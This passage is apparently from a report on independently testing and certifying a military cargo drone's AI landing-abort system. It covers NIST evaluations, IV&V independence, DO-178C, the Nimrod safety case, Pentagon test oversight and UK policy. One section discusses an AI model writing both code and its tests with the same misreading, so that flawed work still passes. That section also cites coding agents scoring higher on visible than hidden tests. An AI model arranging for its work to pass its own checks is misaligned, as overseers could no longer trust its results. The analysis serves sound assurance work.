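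The drone's image model can learn patterns specific to the tests without being aware of the test. If earlier trials marked every dummy's position with orange stakes, and pictures from those trials reached the training data, the model may have learned to find the stakes rather than the dummies. The team should survey the positions without leaving marks that the camera can see.

### NIST's tests on withheld data

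The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a civilian testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in 2026. NIST (2026) describes the programme as a neutral third party. Outside organisations supply unreleased datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data. Developers receive scores but never see the test cases.

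The first three tasks are for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. These models are therefore generative, a type that DoDM 5000.101 leaves out. The number of trials comes from NIST's *AITE Overview*. The scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results* as of mid-August 2026, when it listed one example model. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Trials | Measure | Score | 95% interval |
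|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the state of a quantum dot device from a chart | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Check whether software read genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 | 0.549 to 0.572 |
| Decide whether video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 | 0.031 to 0.104 |

The average error rate gives false alarms and misses equal weight, so a model that ignored the picture and always gave the same answer would score 0.5. The example model did worse than that on the genetic task, and with 10,000 trials the result is unlikely to be chance. On the video task, the upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower end despite 3,000 trials. A large number of trials does not guarantee a precise result, especially if a few heavily weighted errors dominate the score.

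NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST's methods for testing language models are also at an early stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its request for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

A defence programme could in principle supply its own data, since NIST wants to eventually handle controlled but unclassified information. For the drone, the data would be recorded landing approaches with the people's positions marked. But the evaluation is in its first phase and has room for very few new tests, and it would score only the model's answers. The test team would still have to fly the drone to find out whether it aborts a landing in time.

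## What independent verification and assurance add

The flight test of F5 will measure how often the drone fails to detect a person during descent, but it will not show that the rotors keep turning for 20 seconds after touchdown, while a soldier runs up to unload the crate. No requirement covers those 20 seconds, so nobody wrote a test for them, and the trace matrix has no empty cell to mark the gap. Someone has to question the list of hazards to find a gap like this, which is a separate task from flying test approaches.

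### Four services under one name

A supplier who offers "independent" checking could mean any of four services.

| Service | What the checkers see | What they can miss | When they must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person inside the developer's firm | Requirements, design and code, every day | A misreading that the whole firm shares | When the first requirement is ready for review |
| Independent testing | What the drone does in the tests they choose | Faults the tests do not trigger; hazards that nobody turned into requirements | Planning starts with the requirements, testing with the first usable build |
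| Independent verification and validation (IV&V) | Concept papers, requirements, design, code and tests, as the developer produces them | Anything outside the agreed scope | With the concept papers |
| Independent safety assessment | The whole argument that the drone is safe enough, including training and maintenance | Faults in code and tests that the assessor did not sample | Before anyone signs the development contract |

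IV&V loses much of its value if it starts late. In NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the framework for its IV&V programme, technical work starts with concept documents and then moves to requirements. A team that joined the drone project at the coding stage would probably have to take the 1% limit and the three strata as given. Independent testing can start later, but it still needs people from outside. For software in its classes A to C, NASA considers it best practice for an organisation outside the development team to plan, conduct, witness and approve the formal tests.

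Independent safety assessment has the widest scope. According to the IET's *Competency framework for independent safety assessors (ISAs)*, a guide from a British engineering institution, the assessor judges both whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system meets them.

The contract determines much of what an assessor can do. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) lists checking that the contract provides for the evidence the safety argument will need as one of the assessor's tasks. According to IET guidance, auditors on UK defence projects can demand access to other companies only if their own contract gives them that right. If a subcontractor labelled the pictures in dataset D2, an assessor without that right might never see the labelling rules.

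### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The usual reference on independence is IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the engineering body IEEE (2025). It scales the checking to a system's integrity level, which plays much the same part as the level of rigour. Engineers who use the standard distinguish three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the checkers did not build the item, and they work out for themselves what it should do.
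- **Managerial:** the checkers decide what to examine, how and when, and nobody on the development side can edit their findings.
- **Financial:** the developer cannot cut off their money.

The National Academies committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in 1993 called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V. One reason may be that an arrangement can have one kind of independence and lack another, as these four ways of checking the drone show.

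| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer from another of the developer's products writes the tests and reports to the drone's project manager | Yes | No | No |
| An outside laboratory chooses its own tests, and the developer pays it month by month | Yes | Yes | No |
| A government team has its own budget, but the developer chooses which requirements it may examine | Yes | No | Yes |
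| A separate organisation with its own budget hires the engineers who trained F4 | No | Yes | Yes |

The engineers who trained F4 could criticise the drone without risking their jobs, but they would keep their old assumptions. If they had always taken "landing zone" to mean the marked pad, they would overlook the strip around it again. The outside laboratory is more likely to notice the strip, but it has a reason to describe the problem gently. Some buyers rule out all four arrangements. JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook, requires all three kinds of independence at every stage of development.

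Froome's more practical test is whether a searching assessment helps or harms the assessor's career. An organisation chart won't show this, but a certifier could ask what happened to the last assessor who delivered bad news. The paying client can also encourage rigorous assessment. IET's *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (2012), a set of slides on British defence projects, raises the worry that whoever pays for an assessment controls it, but also reports terminated contracts where the client did not see the auditor as challenging. A count of those contracts would make the slides more persuasive.

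### What DO-178C counts as independence

The drone's contract applies the civil standard DO-178C to the abort code. The standard requires developers to meet some of its objectives "with independence". Published counts of these objectives differ, and the table compares the most common count with one from Rapita Systems, a supplier of test tools.

| Software level | All objectives | With independence, usual count | With independence, Rapita Systems |
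|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two counts differ by three at every level from A to D. The higher count may include DO-178C's three objectives on liaison with the certification authority, which apply at all four levels. A contract should cite the tables in the standard's annex, which mark each objective separately, rather than the totals.

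The numbers also have no agreed theory behind them. In *Explicate '78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning implicit in DO-178C. They report general agreement that nearly all the objectives were needed, but little agreement on the specific reasons, and even less on why each objective belonged to its level. Thirty is therefore better read as a convention among experts than as a proven measure of how much independence Level A software needs.

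*Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another tool supplier, LDRA, summarises the official guidance as requiring someone other than an item's developer to verify it, though that person can work for the same company and report to the same manager. The requirement therefore secures some technical independence but no managerial or financial independence.

The rule on writing tests is looser still. Someone other than the programmer must write the tests for low-level requirements, but the programmer may write tests for high-level ones. On the drone, whoever wrote `decide_abort` could therefore also write T1's check that the abort command arrives within the time limit in H1. LDRA justifies this by saying that teams develop high-level requirements more collaboratively, which makes one person's misreading less likely. Collaboration does not prevent a misreading that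 the whole team shares.

DO-178C also takes the system requirements as given. Holloway and Graydon point out that a developer who follows it faithfully may correctly implement bad requirements. The drone could pass all 30 independent checks without anyone asking what the rotors do after touchdown.

### How an assessor works through the drone's trace matrix

Suppose the drone's full trace matrix has 400 links, 60 of them for requirements whose failure could kill someone. An independent assessor receives the matrix and build 14 of the software.

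1. **Sample the links.** The assessor reads all 60 safety links and picks 59 of the other 340 at random. The developer has no say in the choice. If all 59 are sound, the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 340 are bad, by the same formula that applies to flights without a miss. If one is bad, the assessor reads more.
2. **Read the tests behind the links.** T2 checks that the drone resumes its descent only after 10 seconds without a "person" label. It sends one label, waits, and passes if the descent resumes on time. It never sends another label after 8 seconds, so it would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to restart the timer.
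3. **Write new tests from the requirement alone.** Without looking at the code, the assessor takes S2, "Do not resume a descent onto a person", and asks how the drone could break it. One new test sends a "person" label and then switches off the image computer.
4. **Rerun the results.** The assessor installs build 14 on a bench computer that the developer does not control, checks its fingerprint and repeats T1 to T5. For the image model, the assessor replays some recorded approaches and compares F5's labels with those in the test report.
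5. **Look for missing hazards.** The assessor spends a day with supply troops, watches them unload a drone, and notices the rotors.

The test with the image computer switched off finds a fault. H2 lets the drone resume after 10 seconds without a "person" label, and this condition is also met when the computer is off and sends no labels. The drone starts to descend, H5 makes it abort immediately, and it climbs and waits another 10 seconds. It repeats this until the battery runs low, then makes an emergency descent with no working detector. The domain table excludes emergency descents, so neither the landing rule nor its tests apply. T2 and T5 both pass because each checks only one requirement.

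Froome advises against the assessor rewriting H2, because the assessor would then be partly responsible for the argument they are supposed to judge. The assessor can say what is wrong and why, and point to published guidance or similar projects, but the developer has to write the new requirement.

A weaker assessor would confirm only that the developer has a procedure for tracing requirements, that people signed the forms, and that no cell is empty. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) warned that such a review lets problems "slip through the cracks" unless someone also keeps examining the software itself. Froome's reason for examining the product is that safety is a property of the equipment, whatever process produced it. In the drone example, a process review would have approved T2.

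### What outside checking costs and what it finds

A common argument for early checking is that correcting a fault during testing costs 10 to 100 times less than correcting it after delivery. NASA's software handbook gives this range but attributes it only to "historical data".

Suppose a fault in the drone's software costs $50,000 to correct before delivery, and an outside team costs $2 million. If the same fault would cost $500,000 to correct after delivery, the team has to find five such faults to pay for itself. If it would cost $5 million, one is enough. The range is too wide to settle whether a programme should hire the team. It also compares early with late correction, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would find more faults than the developer's own staff.

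Measuring what an outside team adds requires knowing which faults the developer would have found anyway. Suppose the developer's reviewers find 40 faults, and an outside team, working without their list, finds 30 at a total cost of about $2 million. If 24 of those 30 are also on the developer's list, the outside team has added six faults, at about $333,000 each. Counting all 30 would put the cost at about $67,000 per fault and make the team look five times as productive.

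The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain:

total faults ≈ (developer's count × outsiders' count) ÷ faults found by both

For the drone, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50 faults. The two teams have found 46 different faults, so about four remain. The formula assumes that faults the developer missed are no harder for the outsiders to find than any others. If both teams tend to miss the same subtle faults, more than four remain, and the calculation won't show this.

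Even a careful count of faults doesn't measure how serious each one is. One of the six added faults might cause a death while the other five cause only misspelled log entries. A developer may also write a better T2 knowing that an outsider will read it, and a fault count doesn't include this benefit of outside checking.

Without relying on a cost ratio, the National Academies committee argued that a programme should widen the scope of IV&V regardless of the price when an undiscovered error would be very costly, especially if software changes are large and deadlines critical. It noted that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to narrow the scope instead. The committee's advice is a sensible judgement about priorities, but a programme office cannot use it to work out whether the second $2 million spent on IV&V would find as much as the first. Neither NASA's range nor the committee's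 advice isolates the effect of independence. A study could do so by giving in-house and outside checkers the same software and equal time, then comparing the dangerous faults that only one group found.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The British government commissioned an inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

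British rules already required a safety case, a written argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work between 2001 and 2005, and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was nominally checking the work as independent adviser.

In the executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. The company gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the task. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team then classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

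The safety case lacked an independent assessment. The project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit it, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. Somebody needed a clear duty to read the reports and question them. More organisational distance would not have helped, since QinetiQ was already a separate company.

Looking up ten hazards would not have taken long, and would almost certainly have revealed that the work was unfinished. With 40% of the hazards open, the chance that ten chosen at random would all be closed is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%. It is less certain that the person checking would also have recognised the danger of the hot pipe, because Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

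More outsiders alone would not have fixed the Nimrod's safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that consultants with little practical knowledge of an aircraft routinely wrote military safety cases in back offices. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed. Audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and an independent authority to regulate them. For the drone, the supply troops should help write the safety argument, and the assessor's role should be limited to challenging it.

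The government created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010. According to MAA (2014), ministers accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. They rejected a proposed professional body for safety experts.

### When one AI model writes the code and the tests

An AI model can now write both the drone's abort code and the tests for it. Suppose an engineer gives requirement H2 to a model, which writes the code for `hold_off`, and a colleague asks the same model to write test T2. Both times, the model interprets "10 s without a 'person' label" to include ten seconds with no output from a failed computer. The code therefore resumes the descent after those ten seconds, and the test passes because it expects the same behaviour.

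The record would list different people for the code and the test. It might therefore satisfy the letter of DO-178C's rule even though a single misreading had affected both, which the rule exists to prevent. LDRA notes that a qualified tool may replace the second person if its evaluation is equivalent. A certifier should not accept the model that wrote the code as such a tool.

Using a second model may not solve the problem. Wheeler argues in *AI can't mark its own homework* that models trained on similar data, or prompted with the same requirement, may have the same blind spots. Wheeler offers no data and runs a company that sells testing software, but two pieces of research from 2026 support parts of the argument. Yang and Chen's leaderboard calculations allow for related versions of a model failing on the same questions, and *SpecBench* reports a gap between coding agents' scores on visible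 and hidden tests.

Neither result measures how often two models misread a requirement in the same way, because leaderboard questions have fixed answers and the agents in *SpecBench* did not write the tests. How often this happens matters a great deal. Suppose a model misreads 5% of 400 requirements when it writes code, and whoever writes the tests also misreads 5%.

| How the misreadings are related | Requirements misread in both code and test |
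|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 |
| The test author misreads half of those the code author misread | 10 |
| The test author repeats every misreading | 20 |

A better model would misread fewer requirements, which would lower all three numbers. But if the test author repeats every misreading, the tests still won't catch any of the resulting errors.

The drone's developer can reduce the overlap by changing what the test author receives. A model given S2 and a description of the outpost, but neither H2 nor the code, has to infer when a descent would be dangerous. To measure how well the AI-written tests catch misreadings, someone who knows the drone can write 20 plausible misreadings of its requirements, build each one into a separate copy of the code, and count how many the tests catch. A person should choose the misreadings, since a model may be unable to identify its own.

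AI is still useful for this work because it can draft hundreds of tests in the time an engineer takes to write one. Wheeler would let AI draft tests but freeze them before they count towards approval, so that every run on the same build uses the same procedure and pass criteria. For a requirement like S2, a person should also write down the expected result before seeing the model's version.

### Expertise, delay and responsibility

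Developers often object, with some reason, that an outsider cannot understand their system well enough to judge it. Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. Froome accepts that a contractor may refuse an assessor from a rival company, because no confidentiality agreement can remove what the assessor has learned, but the people who know most about cargo drones will often work for a rival. Froome proposes hiring a team with a balance of skills. For the drone, it might include a specialist in image models, a flight-software engineer and someone who has worked at an outpost. Assessors can also ask some of the best questions without understanding neural networks, such as what the drone does when the labels stop.

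Independent checking also takes time. At half an hour per link, reading 119 links takes about 60 hours, and the flight test may have to wait months for snow. LDRA suggests having the checkers work alongside the developers from early on. This can save time overall, because correcting H2 before anyone writes code only means changing a sentence, while correcting it after build 14 means changing the code, rerunning T2 and T5, and possibly repeating flights. The flight test would still depend on snow, so a programme that needs the drone by autumn may have to ask for approval in clear daytime conditions only. The programme can save effort on less dangerous requirements. For S4, which only records aborts, a second person inside the developer's firm is probably enough.

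The Nimrod case is good evidence for the objection that outsiders dilute responsibility. BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the project team could each assume that someone else had done the thinking. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking".

Britain's system of independent safety auditors tries to prevent this by giving the auditor no veto. Froome, who helped write the 1991 defence standard that created the role, explains that the project team accepts full responsibility for safety and may overrule the auditor. The title was originally meant to be "assessor", and the late change to "auditor" has caused confusion ever since about whether the job is to check paperwork or judge safety. DE&S's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Auditor Services* (2016), a bulletin from the defence ministry's purchasing arm, announced a single guide to selecting auditors and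 setting their work for each phase of a project.

An auditor without a veto can be overruled even when they are right. Under Froome's safeguard, the auditor has a right and duty to raise serious concerns directly with the buyer or the contractor, even outside the agreed scope of work, and to take unresolved ones to the safety authorities. If the drone's programme manager decides that 20 seconds of turning rotors is acceptable, the certifier should receive the assessor's finding and the manager's written reasons for overruling it.

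## Who has the authority and staff to test independently

Some officials have stronger powers than an independent assessor. They can demand a test, see the data or hold up production until they have reported. In the United States, most of these powers belong to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a Pentagon office of the same name (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

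### What the law lets the test director do

The director's general powers come from section 139 of title 10 of the US Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The President can dismiss the director, but must give Congress the reasons. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the director can take a concern to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval.

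The director can send observers to any operational test and see any record in the department that the office needs for its work. For the drone, that would include the government team's recordings of F5's approaches. The law covers only records in the department, so access to the developer's own files would depend on the contract. The director can advise the people who run developmental testing but cannot take charge of it.

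The power to delay comes from section 4171, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces. For a major weapon programme, it sets this order:

1. The director approves the operational test plan and its funding in writing. Testing cannot start before this.
2. The armed forces carry out the test. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also have in combat, and computer simulation alone does not count.
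3. The director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat.
4. Once Congress has the report, the department may decide whether to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches.

The director cannot veto full production. The department must wait for the director's report, but the report does not have to be favourable. The Secretary could order full production even if the report found that the system had failed, although Congress would have the same report and could refuse the money. The department can also send a system into use before the production decision. The director must then report "as soon as practicable", but troops may already be relying on the system by then.

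These rules might not apply to the cargo drone. "Major" programmes are mostly the expensive ones, and a small unarmed drone would probably fall below the threshold. The director could designate it as major, which would require written approval of the test plan and a report to Congress. Designation would not trigger the separate ban on leaving low-rate production before the initial operational test is complete, because that ban covers only major weapon systems. For a smaller programme, the drone's own military service would have more say over its testing.

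### The exemption for new software programmes

Congress loosened these rules in December 2025. Section 218 of the annual defence act, which PolicyRisk includes in its notes to section 4171, created an alternative test pathway. Programmes on this pathway do not need a test master plan or an initial operational test. DOT&E cannot require a particular test plan from them or require them to get its approval before a test.

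In return, the office gets unrestricted access to all the military departments' raw test data on these programmes, and it evaluates that data throughout each programme's life. The government must own the data. Developers can submit their own results, and the service's test strategy must include a process for validating them independently "if needed".

This arrangement has advantages for AI. A developer may retrain the drone's image model every month, and testers would learn little about F8 from one large test of F5. With continuous access to data, they could find a bad update much sooner than with a test held once every few years.

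The drawback of the alternative pathway is that DOT&E can no longer require the right test beforehand. Under the ordinary rules, the director could refuse to approve a test plan with no approaches over snow, but on the alternative pathway the director could only point out afterwards that the data contained none, even with full access to the programme's records.

The act is less clear about which programmes qualify. It covers any programme the Secretary designates, as well as defence programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025. That wording appears to include new software programmes automatically, but War on the Rocks describes them as having access to the pathway but not a guarantee of it. The department's guidance was due in mid-June 2026. A 2026 Senate bill listed by BillSponsor has a section on improving the pathway, so the rules may change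 again.

DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* announced plans to overhaul the office's test policy and to draw on data from a programme's whole life, including contractor testing. Using contractor data makes it more important to know how the contractor chose the tests.

### The review for autonomous weapons

If the army armed the drone and let it choose its own targets, the drone would need a different kind of approval. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2023, covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that meet its criteria need a senior review at two points. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment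 replaces the research official. The test director belongs to the working group that advises on these reviews but does not approve the weapons.

The directive is department policy, so the department can change it. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. That statement concerns the previous version of the directive, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that a review took place.

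Whether a weapon needs the review also depends on what counts as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department's definitions need an update, given the lack of agreement about the term. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the department 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That period ended in early September, so a programme should check which version of the directive applies to it.

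The review may also become relevant to more weapons. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

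The table shows who can set each check aside.

| Check | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational test of a major weapon system | Section 4171 | Congress, which has exempted programmes on the alternative pathway |
| Test director's written approval of the plan | Section 4171 | Congress, with the same exemption |
| Test director's access to the department's data | Section 139 | Congress |
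| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | DoDD 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, in urgent military need |
| Independent test data for AI | DoDM 5000.101 | The department, by changing or waiving its own manual |
| Responsible-AI tenets | A 2021 memo | The department |

The checks written specifically for AI and autonomy are all in the lower half of the table, where the department can change them without going to Congress.

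### Fewer people to use the powers

In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian workforce. A June 2026 GAO review found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
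| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total of these rows** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The first column totals 89, so 37 of the original 126 posts are unexplained. Some may have belonged to units that the reorganisation closed. Cyber and space recovered most of their posts, but air and land, the two areas most likely to handle a cargo drone, are still at less than half their former size.

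DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staffing was not the only cause. Military Times (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, counts 99 programmes removed, including the Army's new rifle. GAO's totals give a net fall of 92, and a few additions to the list could explain the difference.

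Even with the shorter list, each person has more to do. There were about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts (265 ÷ 126) and almost four by January 2026 (173 ÷ 45). These ratios are crude because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military officers and contractors. But the officers who assess individual programmes also told GAO that the cuts had left them with more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

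Coverage is thinnest among programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for building prototypes and fielding equipment. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to GAO briefing slides cited by the Office of Senator Warren. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Its officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the faster route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but GAO did not report any case of a service doing so.

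The reorganisation also showed that a right to see test data is useful only if staff can access the data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, managed DOT&E's central store of test data under contract. When the department stopped the contract, the office's staff lost access for about two months. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own store.

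DOT&E also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had held senior executive rank, which put them on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The office replaced them with lower-ranking staff who also kept their existing jobs. The test director can still go straight to the Secretary, but most disagreements over a test plan start at much lower levels, where an official's rank can affect whether a programme office responds.

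Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year and a more efficient and lethal force. The members of Congress who signed the August letter complained that the department had still not produced the analysis behind the order. GAO's evidence is also limited, because much of it comes from staff describing the effects of cuts to their own office. GAO identified a greater risk of undocumented faults but did not confirm that one had reached troops, though a smaller test office is also less likely to find such a case.

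Since December 2025, section 139 has required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, but it does not specify how many posts or programmes that money should cover. DOT&E was still analysing its workload in June 2026, so neither side could show that 45 posts were enough or that 126 had been necessary.

### The end of public test reports

DOT&E used to post weapons' test results online in its unclassified annual reports. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all of these reports from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Terrill (2026) reported the following month, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation.

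The letter argues that Congress always intended the public to have these reports, but Section 139 is narrower. It requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version free of distribution controls, and does not mention a website. The department could therefore remove the reports and still comply, provided Congress kept receiving them, though Congress could post them itself.

The removal still makes a certifier's work harder. Someone assessing the cargo drone could have used earlier reports to see how similar aircraft had failed, or whether a supplier's last product had met its requirements. Allied governments and outside researchers could have done the same. They now have to ask for copies or rely on what the supplier tells them.

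### The office for responsible AI

GAO's second report, *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 14 October 2026. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) oversees responsible AI across the department, while the services and agencies put it into practice. The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one level lower.

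GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ reports that six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. This may be a good sign, since a team has to look for risks to find them. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding, which is more worrying. Some projects were at an early stage, but if a team leaves monitoring until later, the system may not record the data the team needs.

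The division that helps teams with these questions had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times reported that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO's office was restructuring. A council for sharing solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter when GAO reported. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

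Even with all ten posts filled, the division would lack DOT&E's power to delay a production decision. It advises and assesses, and its duties include speeding up the adoption of AI. Three people could help the drone's programme office write a monitoring plan, but they could not do that for 378 uses of AI.

### The case for speed and the reply

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 treats delay itself as a danger. It sets a target of adopting new AI models within 30 days of their public release and provides for a board that can waive rules hindering adoption. The board is part of the department, so it can waive the department's own requirements but not an act of Congress. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

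The argument behind this is serious. If soldiers are dying on supply convoys, even a mediocre drone might save lives during the months that testing would delay it. An enemy who updates software every week can also make a year-old test result worthless. The existing test system has faults too, which its defenders should admit. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising test policy, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuous input from users. The department fully agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. According to the August letter, it had not yet addressed any of them.

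Critics reply that speed and testing need not conflict. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations, since testing shows users a system's limits. In September 2026, three Democratic senators wrote that the department had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Republican congressman Don Bacon had also complained, at a hearing in May 2025, of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

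The critics are right that GAO's recommendations conflict with the staff cuts. Involving testers early requires more testers, or at least doesn't free any of them from later work, and someone also has to read the continuous data. The case for speed is therefore strongest if it means cutting paperwork while keeping the analysts.

The 30-day target shows how the dispute depends on what a programme wants to prove. Suppose the drone's team had 30 days to test a new model in dust or snow, and flew ten approaches a day without a miss. With the modest correlation between same-day results assumed earlier (*ρ* = 0.1), the 300 approaches are worth about 158 independent ones. The upper 95% bound on the miss rate would be 1.9%, almost twice the limit. The team could detect a bad model within the month, but would need longer to approve a good one.

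The target is for publicly released models, so it would not apply to the drone's specially trained image model. Most of the models it does affect are generative, and DoDM 5000.101 excludes generative models. However, a June 2026 analysis found that the department's existing software policy already covers AI testing. If that is correct, the immediate need is for people to apply the policy rather than for another manual.

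The government plans an evaluation harness, which is software that runs the same tests on any model and scores the answers. It could speed up some of this work by letting the government compare a new language model with the old one within days, on questions the supplier has never seen. It would help less with the drone, whose testers have to wait for snow. Its value would also depend on who writes the tests and whether a poor score can stop a deployment.

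In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside audits. These audits concern controls inside the companies, so a good result would not show that a fielded system containing one of their models works.

### Britain's division of responsibility

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, relies more on the organisations that use AI. It is ministry policy and is not backed by an equivalent of section 4171. The project team must produce the evidence that its AI is dependable. Each defence organisation that develops or uses AI appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people.

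This makes it easier to find the person responsible, which addresses the difficulty Bacon raised about the Pentagon. But the senior officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and may share its deadlines and budget. The officer can therefore be technically independent of the developer without being managerially or financially independent of the buyer.

Other British bodies provide some of the missing independence. An independent safety auditor can challenge the cargo drone's safety argument but has no veto, and the Military Aviation Authority regulates whether the drone is fit to fly. The authority's approval would not cover every use of the image model. If the same model later counted people at a checkpoint on the ground, the authority would have no part in approving it, and the main check would again be the senior officer in the organisation using it.

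## Deciding whether to certify, and reviewing the decision after changes

The official deciding whether to certify the drone now has F5's flight results. For each stratum, the independent team planned 473 approaches and allowed one miss. The drone missed no targets on clear days, one at night and 14 in dust or snow. The assessor had also found that the drone would resume its descent after the image computer failed, so the developer rewrote H2. As a result, the drone now carries build 15 of the software, but the team tested build 14.

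Programmes often turn these facts into a decision with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

### An assurance case for the landing

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense advises programmes to start with a claim about the whole system and divide it until each part is specific enough to support with evidence. They should also record the reasons a claim might fail, which specialists call defeaters.

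The main claim about the drone is that, with F5 and build 15 installed, it can land at outposts in all three strata without unacceptable risk to people on the ground.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On clear days, the drone misses the person on at most 1% of approaches | No misses in 473 approaches | The upper 95% bound is 0.6% | The recorder's clock may have drifted, making late aborts look timely |
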